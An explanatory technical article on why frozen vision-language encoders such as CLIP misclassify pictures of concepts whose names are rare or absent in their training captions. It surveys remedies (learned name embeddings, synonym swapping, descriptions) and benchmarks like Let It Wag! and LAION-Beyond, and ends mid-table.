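# Unfamiliar concept names in frozen vision-language encoders, and learned name embeddings as a remedy

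## How a frozen image-text encoder uses a name

An image-text encoder is a pair of neural networks that place pictures and sentences in a common space. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, the text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length, and developers train the two together so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, and OpenCLIP is an open reproduction. Such a model can classify pictures without labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification. A user types the candidate names, and the model compares the picture with a sentence containing each name, such as "a photo of a teapot", and chooses the name whose sentence is closest.

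The method depends heavily on the names. In *LiteEmbed*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2026) tested CLIP on photographs of anarsa, a traditional Indian sweet, and the model labelled none of them correctly. The word may have been too rare in the training captions for the text encoder to place it near pictures of the sweet, even if the image encoder represents those pictures well. Retraining the whole model for one concept is hard to justify. CLIP ViT-B/16, the version used in much of this research, has about 150 million parameters, and Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, warn that fine-tuning all of them might damage what the model has already learned. Many researchers therefore keep the encoders frozen, meaning that none of their weights change, and train a small set of added parameters instead. One option is to learn a new input vector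 from a few pictures and use it to replace the name.

### Training on pictures and captions

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Each training step uses a batch of N = 32,768 pairs. The image encoder turns each image into a vector, the image feature, and the text encoder turns each text into a vector, the text feature. The model scales every feature to length 1 and computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The results form an N × N table with the true pairs on its diagonal.

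Training then raises the diagonal entries relative to all the others. If s<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity of picture i and caption j, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The left term is small when picture i resembles its own caption more than the other 32,767 captions in the batch. The right term compares caption i with the pictures in the same way. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences. This method is called contrastive pretraining. As the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) points out, its only supervision is which text came with which image.

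The encoder learns to match whole pictures with whole captions, without labels connecting the word "teapot" to the teapot in the picture. It links a name to pictures through the captions that contain the name, and the link only needs to be precise enough for this matching task. If every caption containing "anarsa" also says "Indian sweet on a steel plate", the model can match pictures and captions correctly while learning almost nothing about the word "anarsa" itself.

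### From a typed name to a text feature

After training, the user supplies a name and a template, the sentence around the name. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, describe what happens to "a photo of a dog" inside CLIP:

1. The tokenizer converts the text to lower case and splits it into tokens by byte pair encoding. This scheme builds a vocabulary by merging characters that often occur side by side, so that common words become single tokens and uncommon ones break into fragments. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, each with a numeric ID.
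2. The tokenizer adds a marker at the start and another at the end, and limits the whole sequence to 77 positions.
3. A table turns each ID into its token embedding, a vector of 512 numbers.
4. The text encoder, a Transformer network, processes the sequence of embeddings and mixes information between positions.
5. The output at the end marker, after a normalisation and a final matrix multiplication, is the text feature.

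Token embeddings and text features belong to different spaces, though they are easy to confuse because both are 512 numbers long in ViT-B/16. A token embedding is an input to the text encoder and means little until the encoder has combined it with its neighbours. A text feature is the encoder's output for the whole sentence, and only text features can be compared with image features.

None of these five steps can reject a word. Byte pair encoding can always fall back on short fragments, down to single characters, so the encoder accepts a name that a company coined last week, or a random string of letters, just as it accepts "dog". In every case it returns a vector of length 1, with no flag to show that a word is unfamiliar. Training has pulled the vector for "dog" towards many pictures of dogs, but the direction of the coined name's vector depends on its fragments and the template, and training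 may never have tied that direction to any picture.

The template also affects accuracy. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, Zhou and colleagues gained more than 5 percentage points by adding the word "a" before the class name. Radford and colleagues found that "a photo of a {name}." raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, by 1.3 points over the bare name. They gained another 3.5 points with a template ensemble, which puts each name into 80 templates and uses the average of the 80 text features as the text feature for the class. The averaging happens once per class, so classifying a picture takes no more computation than with a single template.

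An ensemble of templates reduces the effect of any one template's wording, but it cannot supply a meaning that the text encoder lacks. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP models did worse on concepts that were rarer in the training data, whether the prompt was the bare name, a single template or an ensemble of 80 templates.

### From similarities to a decision

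To classify a picture with image feature f among K names with text features w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>K</sub>, CLIP computes the K cosine similarities, divides each by the temperature and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(w_i,f)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(w_j,f)/\tau)}$$

The temperature τ is learned during training. In CLIP, it started at 0.07, and Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100, so τ could not fall below 0.01.

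Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a teapot has similarity 0.28 with "a photo of a teapot", 0.25 with "a photo of a kettle" and 0.20 with "a photo of a saucepan". At temperature 0.01, the small gap between teapot and kettle becomes (0.28 − 0.25)/0.01 = 3, so the odds in favor of teapot are e³, or about 20 to 1. The three probabilities are 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%. At the starting temperature of 0.07, the same gap would give odds of only about 1.5 to 1.

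If the image feature stays fixed but the text feature for "teapot" shifts slightly, so that its similarity with the photograph falls from 0.28 to 0.24, the probability of "teapot" drops to 27% and "kettle" ranks first with 73%. A cosine of 0.28 corresponds to an angle of 73.7 degrees and a cosine of 0.24 to 76.1 degrees, so a turn of less than two and a half degrees changes a confident right answer into a fairly confident wrong one.

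The probabilities in this formula depend only on the differences between similarities. Adding 0.1 to every similarity would not change the probabilities, so no fixed level of similarity marks a name as good or bad. Agarwal and colleagues measured a low average similarity, 0.19, between the text feature for "anarsa" and photographs of the sweet. Accuracy was 0% because, for every photograph, at least one other name on the list scored higher. The same badly placed text feature might have classified the photographs correctly if the other names had been ones like "bicycle" and "giraffe".

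The formula has the same form as a linear classifier, which stores one weight vector per class and compares each picture with all of them. Training normally fits these vectors to labelled pictures, but CLIP's text encoder generates them from the class names, so a bad name gives its class bad weights.

### Four kinds of failure

**The name is absent from every training caption.** Researchers call such a concept out-of-pretraining (OOP), and *Reproducible Vision Language Models Meet Concepts Out of Pre Training* (Chen et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark to isolate such concepts. Claiming that a name is absent requires searching the training captions, as *Seeing Before Naming* (Adineera and Kim, 2026) cautions about its own "novel" concepts. In an older example, *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian et al., 2017) reports that 6 of the 10 supposedly unseen test classes in a popular animal dataset were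 among the ImageNet classes used to train the image network. Every method scored higher on such overlapping classes.

**The name is rare.** It appears in the captions, but too rarely for training to bring its text feature close to the right pictures. How many examples are needed depends on the model as well as the captions. *If you can describe it, they can see it* (2024) tested CLIP models on pictures of moongates, which are circular openings in garden walls. ViT-B/32 recognised 0% of them and the larger ViT-L/14 recognised 79%, although OpenAI had trained both on the same 400 million image-caption pairs. The test set must have been tiny, because the reported figures move in coarse steps, but such a large difference is hard to attribute to chance.

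A class name may be ambiguous, occurring in plenty of captions but attached to several different things. *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models* (Parisot, Yang and McDonagh, 2023) gives the example of "bow", and Radford and colleagues mention "crane" (a bird or a machine) and "boxer" (a dog or an athlete). The template can help by adding context, as in "a photo of a bow, a type of weapon", which removes most of the doubt. It cannot help when two classes in one list share a spelling, which happens in the object-detection dataset LVIS once researchers strip the explanations in parentheses from its class names. The two classes then produce identical sentences with identical text features, so the formula gives them equal probabilities for every picture.

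**The image features do not separate the object.** If pictures of two moth species have practically the same image features, they get practically the same score with any text features. A better name therefore can't separate them, and the remedy has to change the image features.

Absent, rare and ambiguous names all lead to poor alignment, meaning that the text feature of a name does not closely match the image features of the thing. A linear probe, which is a classifier trained on image features alone, can distinguish this problem from a failure of the image features. If the probe separates the classes and the names do not, the problem is in the names. Radford and colleagues made this comparison across many datasets, and on most of them zero-shot CLIP scored 10 to 25 points below a linear classifier on the same features. The image features evidently contain much information that classification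 by name does not use. Some of the gap may have other causes, since the probe learned from labelled pictures in the same dataset it was tested on and could pick up that dataset's peculiarities.

A poor linear probe result is weaker evidence about an encoder's features than a good one, because the probe may have had too few training pictures. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021) found in *CLIP-Adapter* that a linear probe trained on one or two pictures per class barely reached the level of zero-shot CLIP, though the same features support far better results with more training pictures.

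Real cases often involve several problems at once. The classes of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, have scientific names such as "Cristidiscoidea", and *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that zero-shot CLIP classifies them with 3% accuracy. Replacing each name with descriptive words, chosen with the help of a few pictures per class, raised accuracy to 7.25%, so the names were part of the problem. The remaining errors might come from the descriptive words, which were drawn from a pool of about 600 that mostly concerned people, or from image features that do not distinguish closely related species, but the experiment does not separate these two causes.

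### Where each adaptation method acts

The path from input to decision looks like this:

name and template → tokenizer → token embeddings → text encoder → text feature → **cosine similarity** ← image feature ← image encoder ← picture

Four families of methods intervene at different points along it. The table gives their sizes for CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Method | Point of action | Numbers trained | Can a user still add a class by typing its name? |
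|---|---|---|---|
| Learned name embedding | Token embeddings, in the position of the name | 512 per class for one token | Yes, and typed names keep their original text features |
| Context tuning | Token embeddings, in the positions of the template | 2,048 for four vectors that all classes share | Yes, but the tuned template changes every text feature |
| Adapter | Image feature, text feature or both | 131,072 for one two-layer adapter | Yes, but the features it is compared with, or its own, have changed |
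| Linear probe | Replaces the text features altogether | 512 per class, often plus one offset | No |

A learned name embedding is a new row in the table of token embeddings. Parisot and colleagues add one such row per class and put a placeholder where the name would stand, so the tokenizer's output points to the new row. They train on labelled pictures, passing the classification error back through the frozen text encoder and adjusting only the new rows. A name can also occupy several tokens, each represented by 512 numbers.

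Context tuning methods such as CoOp keep the class name as written and learn vectors to replace the surrounding words, such as "a photo of a". Four 512-dimensional vectors shared across all classes contain 4 × 512 = 2,048 learned numbers, regardless of the number of classes. CoOp also has a variant that learns a separate context for each class, but a class added later has no obvious context to use.

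An adapter acts later, on the features the encoder outputs. Gao and colleagues pass the image feature f through two small trained layers A and blend the result with the original, f* = αA(f) + (1 − α)f, where α sets the weight of the new feature. A text adapter does the same to the text features. The middle layer is a quarter as wide as the feature, so with 512-number features one adapter has 2 × 512 × 128 = 131,072 weights, excluding biases. With an image adapter, typed names can still be used as inputs, but they are all compared with altered image features.

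For 100 classes, a linear probe and a set of one-token learned names each train 51,200 numbers. The probe can put its weight vectors anywhere, including places that no sentence would reach. A learned name is less flexible because it has to pass through the frozen text encoder, so it can produce only text features that the encoder can generate. But it remains a piece of text input, which a user can put into other sentences and list beside ordinary typed names. This is what open vocabulary means in practice, and Parisot and colleagues identify its loss as the drawback of the linear probe.

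Even with an open vocabulary, adding a learned name can change the results for existing classes. The learned name does not change the text feature of "kettle", but the softmax compares the scores of both names. If the learned vector for a teapot scores 0.30 on a picture of a kettle and the typed name "kettle" scores 0.28, the model wrongly classifies the picture as a teapot.

### Measuring gain and harm

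Most experiments in this field are K-shot, meaning that the method receives K labelled training pictures per class. In their 2021 paper, Zhou and colleagues used 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pictures per class, tested on the full test set and averaged three runs. With only one picture per class, an unlucky choice can easily distort a single run.

Accuracy on the training classes measures what a model gained from adaptation, but not whether adaptation harmed its performance on other classes. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues proposed the base/new protocol, now the usual way to measure both. They split the classes of each of 11 datasets into equal halves, adapted the model on 16 images per class from one half (the base classes), and tested it separately on each half. For the held-out half (the new classes), the model gets no training images, only the typed names.

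The harmonic mean, H = 2ab/(a + b), then combines the two accuracies, a and b. Xian and colleagues had used it for the same purpose, because a very high score on the trained classes can keep an arithmetic mean high even when the other score is low. With 90% on base classes and 50% on new ones, the arithmetic mean is 70% and the harmonic mean is 64.3%.

Averaged over the 11 datasets, unadapted CLIP scores 69.34% on the base classes and 74.22% on the new ones, which gives a harmonic mean of 71.70%. The new classes happen to be easier, so a method that scores 72% on both has improved on CLIP for the base classes but done worse for the new ones. Each score should therefore be compared with unadapted CLIP's score on the same classes.

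Testing base and new classes separately is also lenient, because a picture of a new class is compared only with new names. A learned name that would wrongly attract the picture is not among the options. Zhou and colleagues also ran a test with base and new names in one list, and unadapted CLIP fell to 65.22%, only because each picture was compared with twice as many names. Xian and colleagues computed their harmonic mean under this harder condition, so it doesn't measure the same thing as a harmonic mean from the base/new protocol.

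In this protocol, a "new" class is one that was not used in the adaptation. One of the held-out scene classes in the 2022 experiments is "wind farm", a common phrase that probably appeared in CLIP's 400 million training captions. High accuracy on new classes therefore shows that adaptation preserved the model's existing ability to recognize classes with familiar names, but not how well it would handle names that were rare in the captions.

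## Rare names in the training data, and swapping them for common ones

To measure how accuracy falls as names get rarer, researchers first have to count how often each concept occurs in the training data. This is laborious with hundreds of millions of captioned but unlabelled images, and impossible for the original CLIP because OpenAI has not released its training data. Researchers therefore count concepts in public datasets such as LAION-400M, 400 million image-text pairs from the web that the OpenCLIP project used to train its own models.

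### Counting concepts in captions and pictures

Udandarao and colleagues drew up a list of 4,029 concepts from 27 tasks that are commonly used to test image-text models. A concept is a class name such as "tench", or a noun from a caption or prompt. They counted these concepts in five training collections of between 3 million and 400 million pairs, and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models: 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. The count for each concept has three steps:

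1. **Search the captions.** A program reduces the words in every caption to their dictionary forms and builds an index that lists, for each word, the captions containing it. For a name of several words, it looks up each word separately and keeps the captions that contain all of them.
2. **Search the pictures.** RAM++, a pretrained tagging model, takes the list of concepts with a short description of each and estimates the probability that a picture shows each one. A picture counts only if the probability reaches 0.7, because lower thresholds let in too many wrong pictures.
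3. **Intersect the two lists.** The final count includes only pairs in which both the caption and the picture contain the concept.

The third step matters because captions often mention things the picture does not show. The picture and caption shared no listed concept in 36% of pairs in YFCC-15M, a collection of Flickr photographs, compared with 5% in LAION-400M. Udandarao and colleagues also checked 200 random pairs from each collection by hand and judged 40.5% mismatched in YFCC-15M and 7% in LAION-400M, close to the automatic figures.

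The intersection also removes many errors from the caption search, which ignores word order. A caption about "a letter and a bottle opener" would match "letter opener", but the tagging model should reject the picture. However, the method misses any pair that either search fails to find, so some counts are too low.

### What ten times as many examples buys

When Udandarao and colleagues plotted average accuracy against the count n on a logarithmic scale, the points lay close to a straight line:

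$$\text{accuracy}(n)\approx a+b\,\log_{10} n$$

Multiplying n by ten adds 1 to the logarithm, so accuracy rises by b percentage points whatever the starting count. Adding 90 pairs to 10 therefore improves accuracy as much as adding 90,000 to 10,000. The trend also held for retrieval, and more weakly for image generators.

An appendix to the paper gives the average classification accuracy, in percent, for concepts grouped by count:

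| Training data and model | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M, ResNet-50 | 5.1 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 32.9 | 44.3 |
| CC-12M, ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M, ViT-B/16 | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-B/16 | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |
| LAION-400M, ViT-L/14 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 67.6 | 76.7 |

For ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M, accuracy rises 18.6 points over the three tenfold steps from the 1–10 group to the last column, or about 6 points per step. The same architecture trained on CC-12M starts much lower and gains about 10 points per step. The steps are uneven (5.0, 4.2 and 9.4 points for LAION-400M), so the straight line is only an approximation.

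With the smaller collections, concepts with a count of zero do clearly worse than concepts with a count of 1 to 10. With LAION-400M the difference disappears, and for ViT-L/14 the zero-count concepts even do slightly better. An accuracy above 50% would be remarkable if these names had never occurred in training, so the count probably missed many that did. Udandarao and colleagues left zero counts out of their main analysis because the counting method can miss concepts, though the trend held when they included them. The zero column is therefore weak evidence about names that never appear in the captions, which the LAION-Beyond benchmark tests directly.

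Accuracy sometimes dips for the most frequent concepts, at least in the models trained on CC-3M and CC-12M. Many of these concepts have ambiguous names, such as "watch", "bear" and "fly", so a high count can include several meanings of the same word.

Accuracy might also rise with frequency because a concept with many training pairs is more likely to have training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues started from a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, which has 200 million pairs, and removed the 50 million most similar to test pictures. A ViT-B/32 trained on the remaining 150 million was much less accurate overall, but its accuracy on a concept still rose log-linearly with the number of training pairs for that concept. They found the same trend in models trained on SynthCI-30M, a collection of 30 million synthetic pairs whose mix of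 concepts differs from that of the web.

These controls make resemblance an unlikely explanation for the whole trend. But neither varies the count of a single concept while keeping everything else fixed, so part of the slope could still come from other properties of common things, such as being easier to recognise.

### A test set of rare concepts

Udandarao and colleagues used their counts to build Let It Wag!, a test set of 290 rare concepts such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. It has about 130,000 pictures, spread evenly over the classes, and they checked the labels by hand. They searched only for pictures dated after January 2023, to limit the overlap with training data. The concepts' median count in LAION-400M is 97.5. A few, including the red-necked grebe, have a count of zero, although the procedure was meant to exclude them.

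All 40 CLIP-type models tested did worse on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 37.9% on Let It Wag!, and its larger ViT-L/14 scored 75.5% and 45.3%. The paper's text describes drops of up to 20 points, but its full results show larger drops for 26 of the 40 models. The models did worse even though Let It Wag! has 290 classes to ImageNet's 1,000, and having fewer classes normally makes the task easier.

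Rare names probably cause only part of the drop. The image features may also contribute, because many of the 290 classes are closely related birds, snakes or aircraft types, such as the Airbus A310 and A300B4, that are hard to tell apart even with good names.

Accuracy on Let It Wag! rose with more training data, a larger model and better filtering. LAION-2B is about five times the size of LAION-400M. If every concept became five times as common, a slope of 6 points per tenfold increase would predict a gain of about 4 points. The ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B scored 5 points higher than the one trained on LAION-400M (44.2% against 39.1%). Keeping LAION-400M but switching to the larger ViT-L/14 raised accuracy by 7.5 points. Better filtering helped even more. A ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp, which is smaller than LAION-2B but more carefully selected, reached 52.9%.

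The best model in the comparison, a ViT-H/14 trained on a further filtered version of DataComp, scored 71.9% on Let It Wag! and 83.4% on ImageNet. Its gap of 11.5 points is the smallest of the 40 models. It dates from 2023, and the drop may well be smaller in current models, but comparable figures for encoders from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026), which clusters training pictures by their visual features, still includes Let It Wag! in its evaluation.

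### Is CLIP robust to imbalance?

*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to point the other way. It compared CLIP with ordinary supervised classifiers, which learn a fixed list of classes. Both kinds of model used a ResNet-50 as the image network and were trained on the same unbalanced data. The study measured the rank correlation between how often a class occurred in training and how accurately the model recognised it. A correlation of 0 would mean that frequency had no consistent effect, and 1 that the model always recognised more frequent classes more accurately.

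On YFCC-15M, the correlation was 0.64 for the supervised classifier and 0.41 for CLIP. The difference was larger for the number of times each model predicted a class, correct or not, which had a correlation with class frequency of 0.82 for the supervised classifier and 0.14 for CLIP. CLIP's predictions were therefore much less biased toward common classes.

Wen and colleagues trace much of the difference to the training task. A supervised classifier compares every picture with all the classes at every step. CLIP compares it only with the captions in the current batch, and a batch of 1,024 pairs from their smaller dataset contained only about 600 of the dataset's roughly 1,000 classes. When the picture shows a rare class, many common classes are therefore missing from the comparison and cannot compete with it. To test this, they trained supervised classifiers on a random subset of the classes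 at each step. The bias towards common classes shrank to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple template captions. More descriptive captions and more training data reduced CLIP's bias further.

The two findings are compatible. Wen and colleagues claim that CLIP suffers less from imbalance than a supervised classifier, but their plots still show lower average accuracy for rare classes. Udandarao and colleagues do not compare CLIP with supervised training. They also average over many concepts with similar counts, which produces a smooth line even if individual concepts lie far above or below it. A rank correlation of 0.41 is consistent with such scatter, since it accounts for only about 17% of the variation in rank.

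A model can recognise some classes well even when their names are rare in its training data. By Wen and colleagues' count, 29 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes occur fewer than ten times in YFCC-15M, yet a CLIP model trained on that collection recognised 12 of them with at least 50% accuracy. The Kuvasz, a dog breed with a count of zero, reached 48%, while the curly-coated retriever, with a count of one, reached only 6%. Frequency therefore helps predict the average accuracy of a large group of names, but it predicts the accuracy of any single name poorly. Wen and colleagues suggest that some classes are harder than others, and that some labels overlap so much that more data would not help, as with ImageNet's separate classes "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

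One of their experiments addresses whether a better text feature can improve accuracy on a rare class. They cut some classes down to a single training picture, or to none. A CLIP model trained from scratch on this data failed on those classes. Accuracy on them improved considerably when they trained only the image encoder and matched it to the frozen text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned the names from far more data. The image encoder could handle a class it had hardly seen if the class's text feature was well placed.

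### Replacing a name with a more common synonym

The easiest way to get a better text feature is to use a different word for the concept. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) start *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* by observing that CLIP reaches 60–80% accuracy on ImageNet overall but stays below 10% on more than ten of its classes. One of these is the night snake. At the time, the chatbot GPT-4V also failed to recognise it, and the image generator DALL-E 3 failed to draw it.

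They counted concepts from captions alone. For each concept, they asked ChatGPT for other common names and collected all LAION captions that contained the original name or any of the alternatives. They then used Llama 2 to compare each caption with a definition of the concept and discard those about something else, such as "tiger shark" for the animal "tiger". Despite the different method, the counts agree well with those of Wen and colleagues, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for ImageNet classes. Texture names are an exception, with a correlation of 0.48.

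The counts showed that the official name of a class is often not its most common one. "ATM", for instance, occurs about ten times as often in LAION as the ImageNet class name "cash machine". Parashar and colleagues turned this into a method called REAL-Prompt, which changes no weights and needs no pictures:

1. Ask a language model for synonyms of each class name.
2. Compare each synonym with all the original class names, using the text encoder, and drop it if it is closer to another class than to its own.
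3. Count the remaining synonyms in the training captions.
4. Put the most frequent one into the usual templates.

The second step, the filter, is essential. ChatGPT suggested "big cat" for "tiger", which the encoder could easily confuse with the ImageNet class "tabby cat". Without the filter, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 39.9% on a dataset of pet breeds and from 59.9% to 10.9% on textures. But the filter relies on the text feature of the original name, which may be badly placed if the name is rare, so it could reject good synonyms for the names that most need them.

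The next table gives accuracy in percent for an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. The baseline uses the original names in OpenAI's templates. The last column shows results for REAL-Linear, a second method that trains a classifier.

| Dataset | Original names | REAL-Prompt | REAL-Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.9 | 63.6 | 65.9 |
| Flowers | 68.0 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Cars | 79.2 | 82.7 | 84.4 |
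| Aircraft | 16.7 | 18.0 | 29.6 |
| CUB (birds) | 63.8 | 64.0 | 74.0 |
| Pets | 86.7 | 88.8 | 89.5 |
| Food | 80.9 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| DTD (textures) | 54.5 | 59.9 | 61.5 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 51.5 | 57.5 | 51.5 |
| Average | 62.7 | 65.8 | 68.5 |

REAL-Prompt gains 3.1 points on average, mostly from flowers, textures, satellite images and cars. It changes almost nothing on birds and food, presumably because those datasets already use the ordinary English names.

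Parashar and colleagues also report that the rarest fifth of the classes gained 4.4 points, compared with 2.1 for the rest. Much of this difference comes from EuroSAT, where the rarest fifth consists of two classes that gained 18 points. Averaged over the other eight datasets, the rarest classes gained 2.6 points and the others 2.5. A more common synonym evidently helps classes with unusual official names, which are not necessarily the rarest classes.

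REAL-Linear also retrieves up to 500 LAION pictures per class whose captions contain any of the synonyms. It trains a linear classifier on the frozen encoder's features of both the pictures and the names, then adds the resulting weights to the text features from REAL-Prompt. For ImageNet, training takes about two minutes on one graphics card.

The improvement on aircraft, from 18.0% to 29.6%, shows that the image features could separate many aircraft that the names did not, even after the encoder had been trained on such pictures with their captions. Unlike an ordinary linear probe, REAL-Linear uses no pictures from the test dataset, only pictures from the collection on which the encoder was trained.

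Retrieval doesn't work when the dataset has too few usable pictures of a class. LAION-400M contains at most one for satellite classes such as "annual crop", and REAL-Linear did no better than the original names on EuroSAT. A version trained on the retrieved pictures without the names fell to 15.6%.

### Scientific and common names of species

Changing the name has the largest effect for living things, because many datasets label them in Latin. In *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2023) replaced names like "Lepus timidus" with English ones like "mountain hare", which they found in online collections and Wikipedia. They tested OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M and searched that dataset's captions for each name. The accuracies here are for ViT-B/32.

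| Dataset | Scientific names found in the captions | Accuracy with scientific names | Accuracy with common names |
|---|---|---|---|
| semi-iNat (mixed species) | 468 of 810 | 6.8% | 13.5% |
| semi-Aves (birds) | 173 of 200 | 7.1% | 39.8% |
| CUB (birds) | 190 of 200 | 6.1% | 56.0% |
| Flowers | 98 of 102 | 66.4% | 61.9% |

The two accuracies in each row come from the same pictures and the same frozen encoders, so only the names can explain the difference. On CUB, the image features were good enough for at least 56% accuracy, but using the scientific names gave only about a tenth of that.

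The CUB row also shows that the model can barely use the birds' scientific names, even though nearly all of them occur in the captions. Parashar and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to missing names, which fits semi-iNat, where 342 of the 810 names are missing. For CUB, the more plausible explanation is that the names occur too rarely, or in captions that do little to connect them to the right bird.

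On Flowers, however, scientific names did better than common ones, as they did on the 336 plant species in semi-iNat (10.8% compared with 9.4%). Gardeners and nurseries often use Latin names, which may be why so many appear in captions. The safest rule is therefore to use the more frequent name for each species. With the larger ViT-L/14, this gave 79.0% on Flowers, compared with 77.3% for scientific names and 73.5% for common ones.

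*Species196* (2023), which introduces another species dataset, likewise reports the best results with common names.

### Adding descriptions and definitions

A longer prompt can also include a description of what the thing looks like. For "tiger", a language model might supply "which has sharp claws", and the encoder receives both the name and the description. If the encoder represents the name poorly, the familiar words in the description might still move the text feature in the right direction.

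For species, adding descriptions helped much less than changing the name. Parashar and colleagues found in 2023 that adding GPT-4's descriptions to scientific names raised accuracy from 6.8% to 8.2% on semi-iNat and from 7.1% to 7.8% on semi-Aves. Adding them to common names made almost no difference on semi-Aves. They suspect that captions seldom combine a species name with a description of this kind, so the encoder was trained on few such sentences. GPT-4 also failed to give useful descriptions of some species, such as the leafhopper Ponana citrina. Today's language models can probably describe more species, but better descriptions would not change how the text encoder processes them.

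The quality of the text matters too. In most models tested on *Species196*, descriptions from a language model worked better as class names than scientific names did, but descriptions from MiniGPT-4, which takes images as input, did worse because many were irrelevant.

On more general datasets, whether longer descriptions help depends on the kind of class. The 2024 comparison by Parashar and colleagues includes CuPL, which uses longer descriptions generated by a language model. CuPL raised accuracy on textures from 54.5% to 59.1%. Textures are visible qualities, so a description can spell them out. On flowers, CuPL lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 65.8%. Combining it with the more frequent synonyms raised flower accuracy to 72.3%, but the synonyms alone reached 76.6%.

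Dictionary definitions work on the same principle and are especially useful for ambiguous names. K-LITE, a method from 2022, adds definitions during pretraining as well, so that the text encoder learns to handle them. This requires training a new model, so it can't be applied to an encoder that is already frozen.

### When no wording helps

Swapping names can help only if the concept has a more familiar name. In semi-iNat, 29 of the 810 species have neither their scientific nor their common name in LAION-400M. Accuracy on insects was low with both scientific and common names (2.9% and 9.8%), although some of those errors may come from species that look alike. The Indian sweet anarsa has no everyday English name, and a newly named product has no synonym.

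Near-synonyms can also change the meaning. For the airliner BAe 146-200, the most frequent synonym that REAL-Prompt found was "Avro RJ85", which is a later version of the aircraft. The swap did no harm when Parashar and colleagues generated pictures with the new name, because the two aircraft look much the same. In a classification task with a separate class for each, it would cause the kind of confusion that the synonym filter is supposed to prevent.

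Descriptions fail when they fit several classes on the list. "A small brown bird with a streaked breast" describes many sparrows, and adding it to the names of two of them would tend to raise both similarities by about the same amount, hardly changing the probabilities. To separate the two, the description has to mention a feature that only one of them has, and the encoder has to connect those words with a small detail in the picture. People tell many pairs of species apart by details that are easy to see but hard to describe, and for those pairs labeled photographs are more informative than any sentence.

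## LAION-Beyond: a test on names missing from the training data

The frequency audits start from a list of concepts and count how often each one occurs. In *Reproducible Vision Language Models Meet Concepts Out of Pre Training*, Chen and colleagues instead looked for names that do not occur in the captions of LAION-400M, then collected pictures of what those names refer to. Their benchmark, LAION-Beyond, has 106,052 pictures of 674 out-of-pretraining (OOP) concepts. For comparison, it also has 51,330 pictures of 324 in-pretraining (IP) concepts, whose names do occur in the captions. Both groups cover the same nine domains, from insects to folk art. The main tests use an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M.

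### Building the benchmark

1. **Choose the domains.** GPT-4 proposed broad categories of visible things with many rare members, and Chen and colleagues selected nine by hand.
2. **Find missing names.** They gave GPT-4 the known names in a domain, asked for more of the same kind, and kept the suggestions that were absent from a list of words and phrases in LAION-400M. They compared everything in lower case, because CLIP's tokenizer ignores capitals. For animals, insects and plants, they took the candidates from iNaturalist and checked both the scientific and the common name. For Pokémon, they went through the official list of the first 1,010 characters.
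3. **Collect pictures.** The pictures of living things come from iNaturalist and the others from Bing and Google image searches. People checked that each picture from the web showed the right thing.
4. **Write captions.** Qwen-VL, a model from Alibaba that takes images as input, wrote a caption for each OOP picture, and people checked these too.

Many of the names for food, attire, folk art, architecture and landmarks are in their original language. Chen and colleagues report that they also checked an English equivalent, unless it was only a general description such as "a hat in Arabian style".

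### Good clusters, poor matches

Chen and colleagues measured clustering accuracy and ordinary zero-shot accuracy with the same frozen image encoder. Clustering accuracy does not involve names. A program groups the image features by similarity, and the usual score is the share of pictures whose group is paired with their class, after pairing each group with one class in the way that makes this share largest. For zero-shot accuracy, the model chooses a name for each OOP picture only from the OOP names in its domain, and for each IP picture only from the IP names.

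| Domain | Number of classes (OOP / IP) | Clustering accuracy, % (OOP / IP) | Zero-shot accuracy, % (OOP / IP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 92 / 42 | 37.3 / 40.3 | 19.7 / 41.7 |
| Insects and spiders | 106 / 52 | 48.3 / 50.4 | 16.9 / 33.3 |
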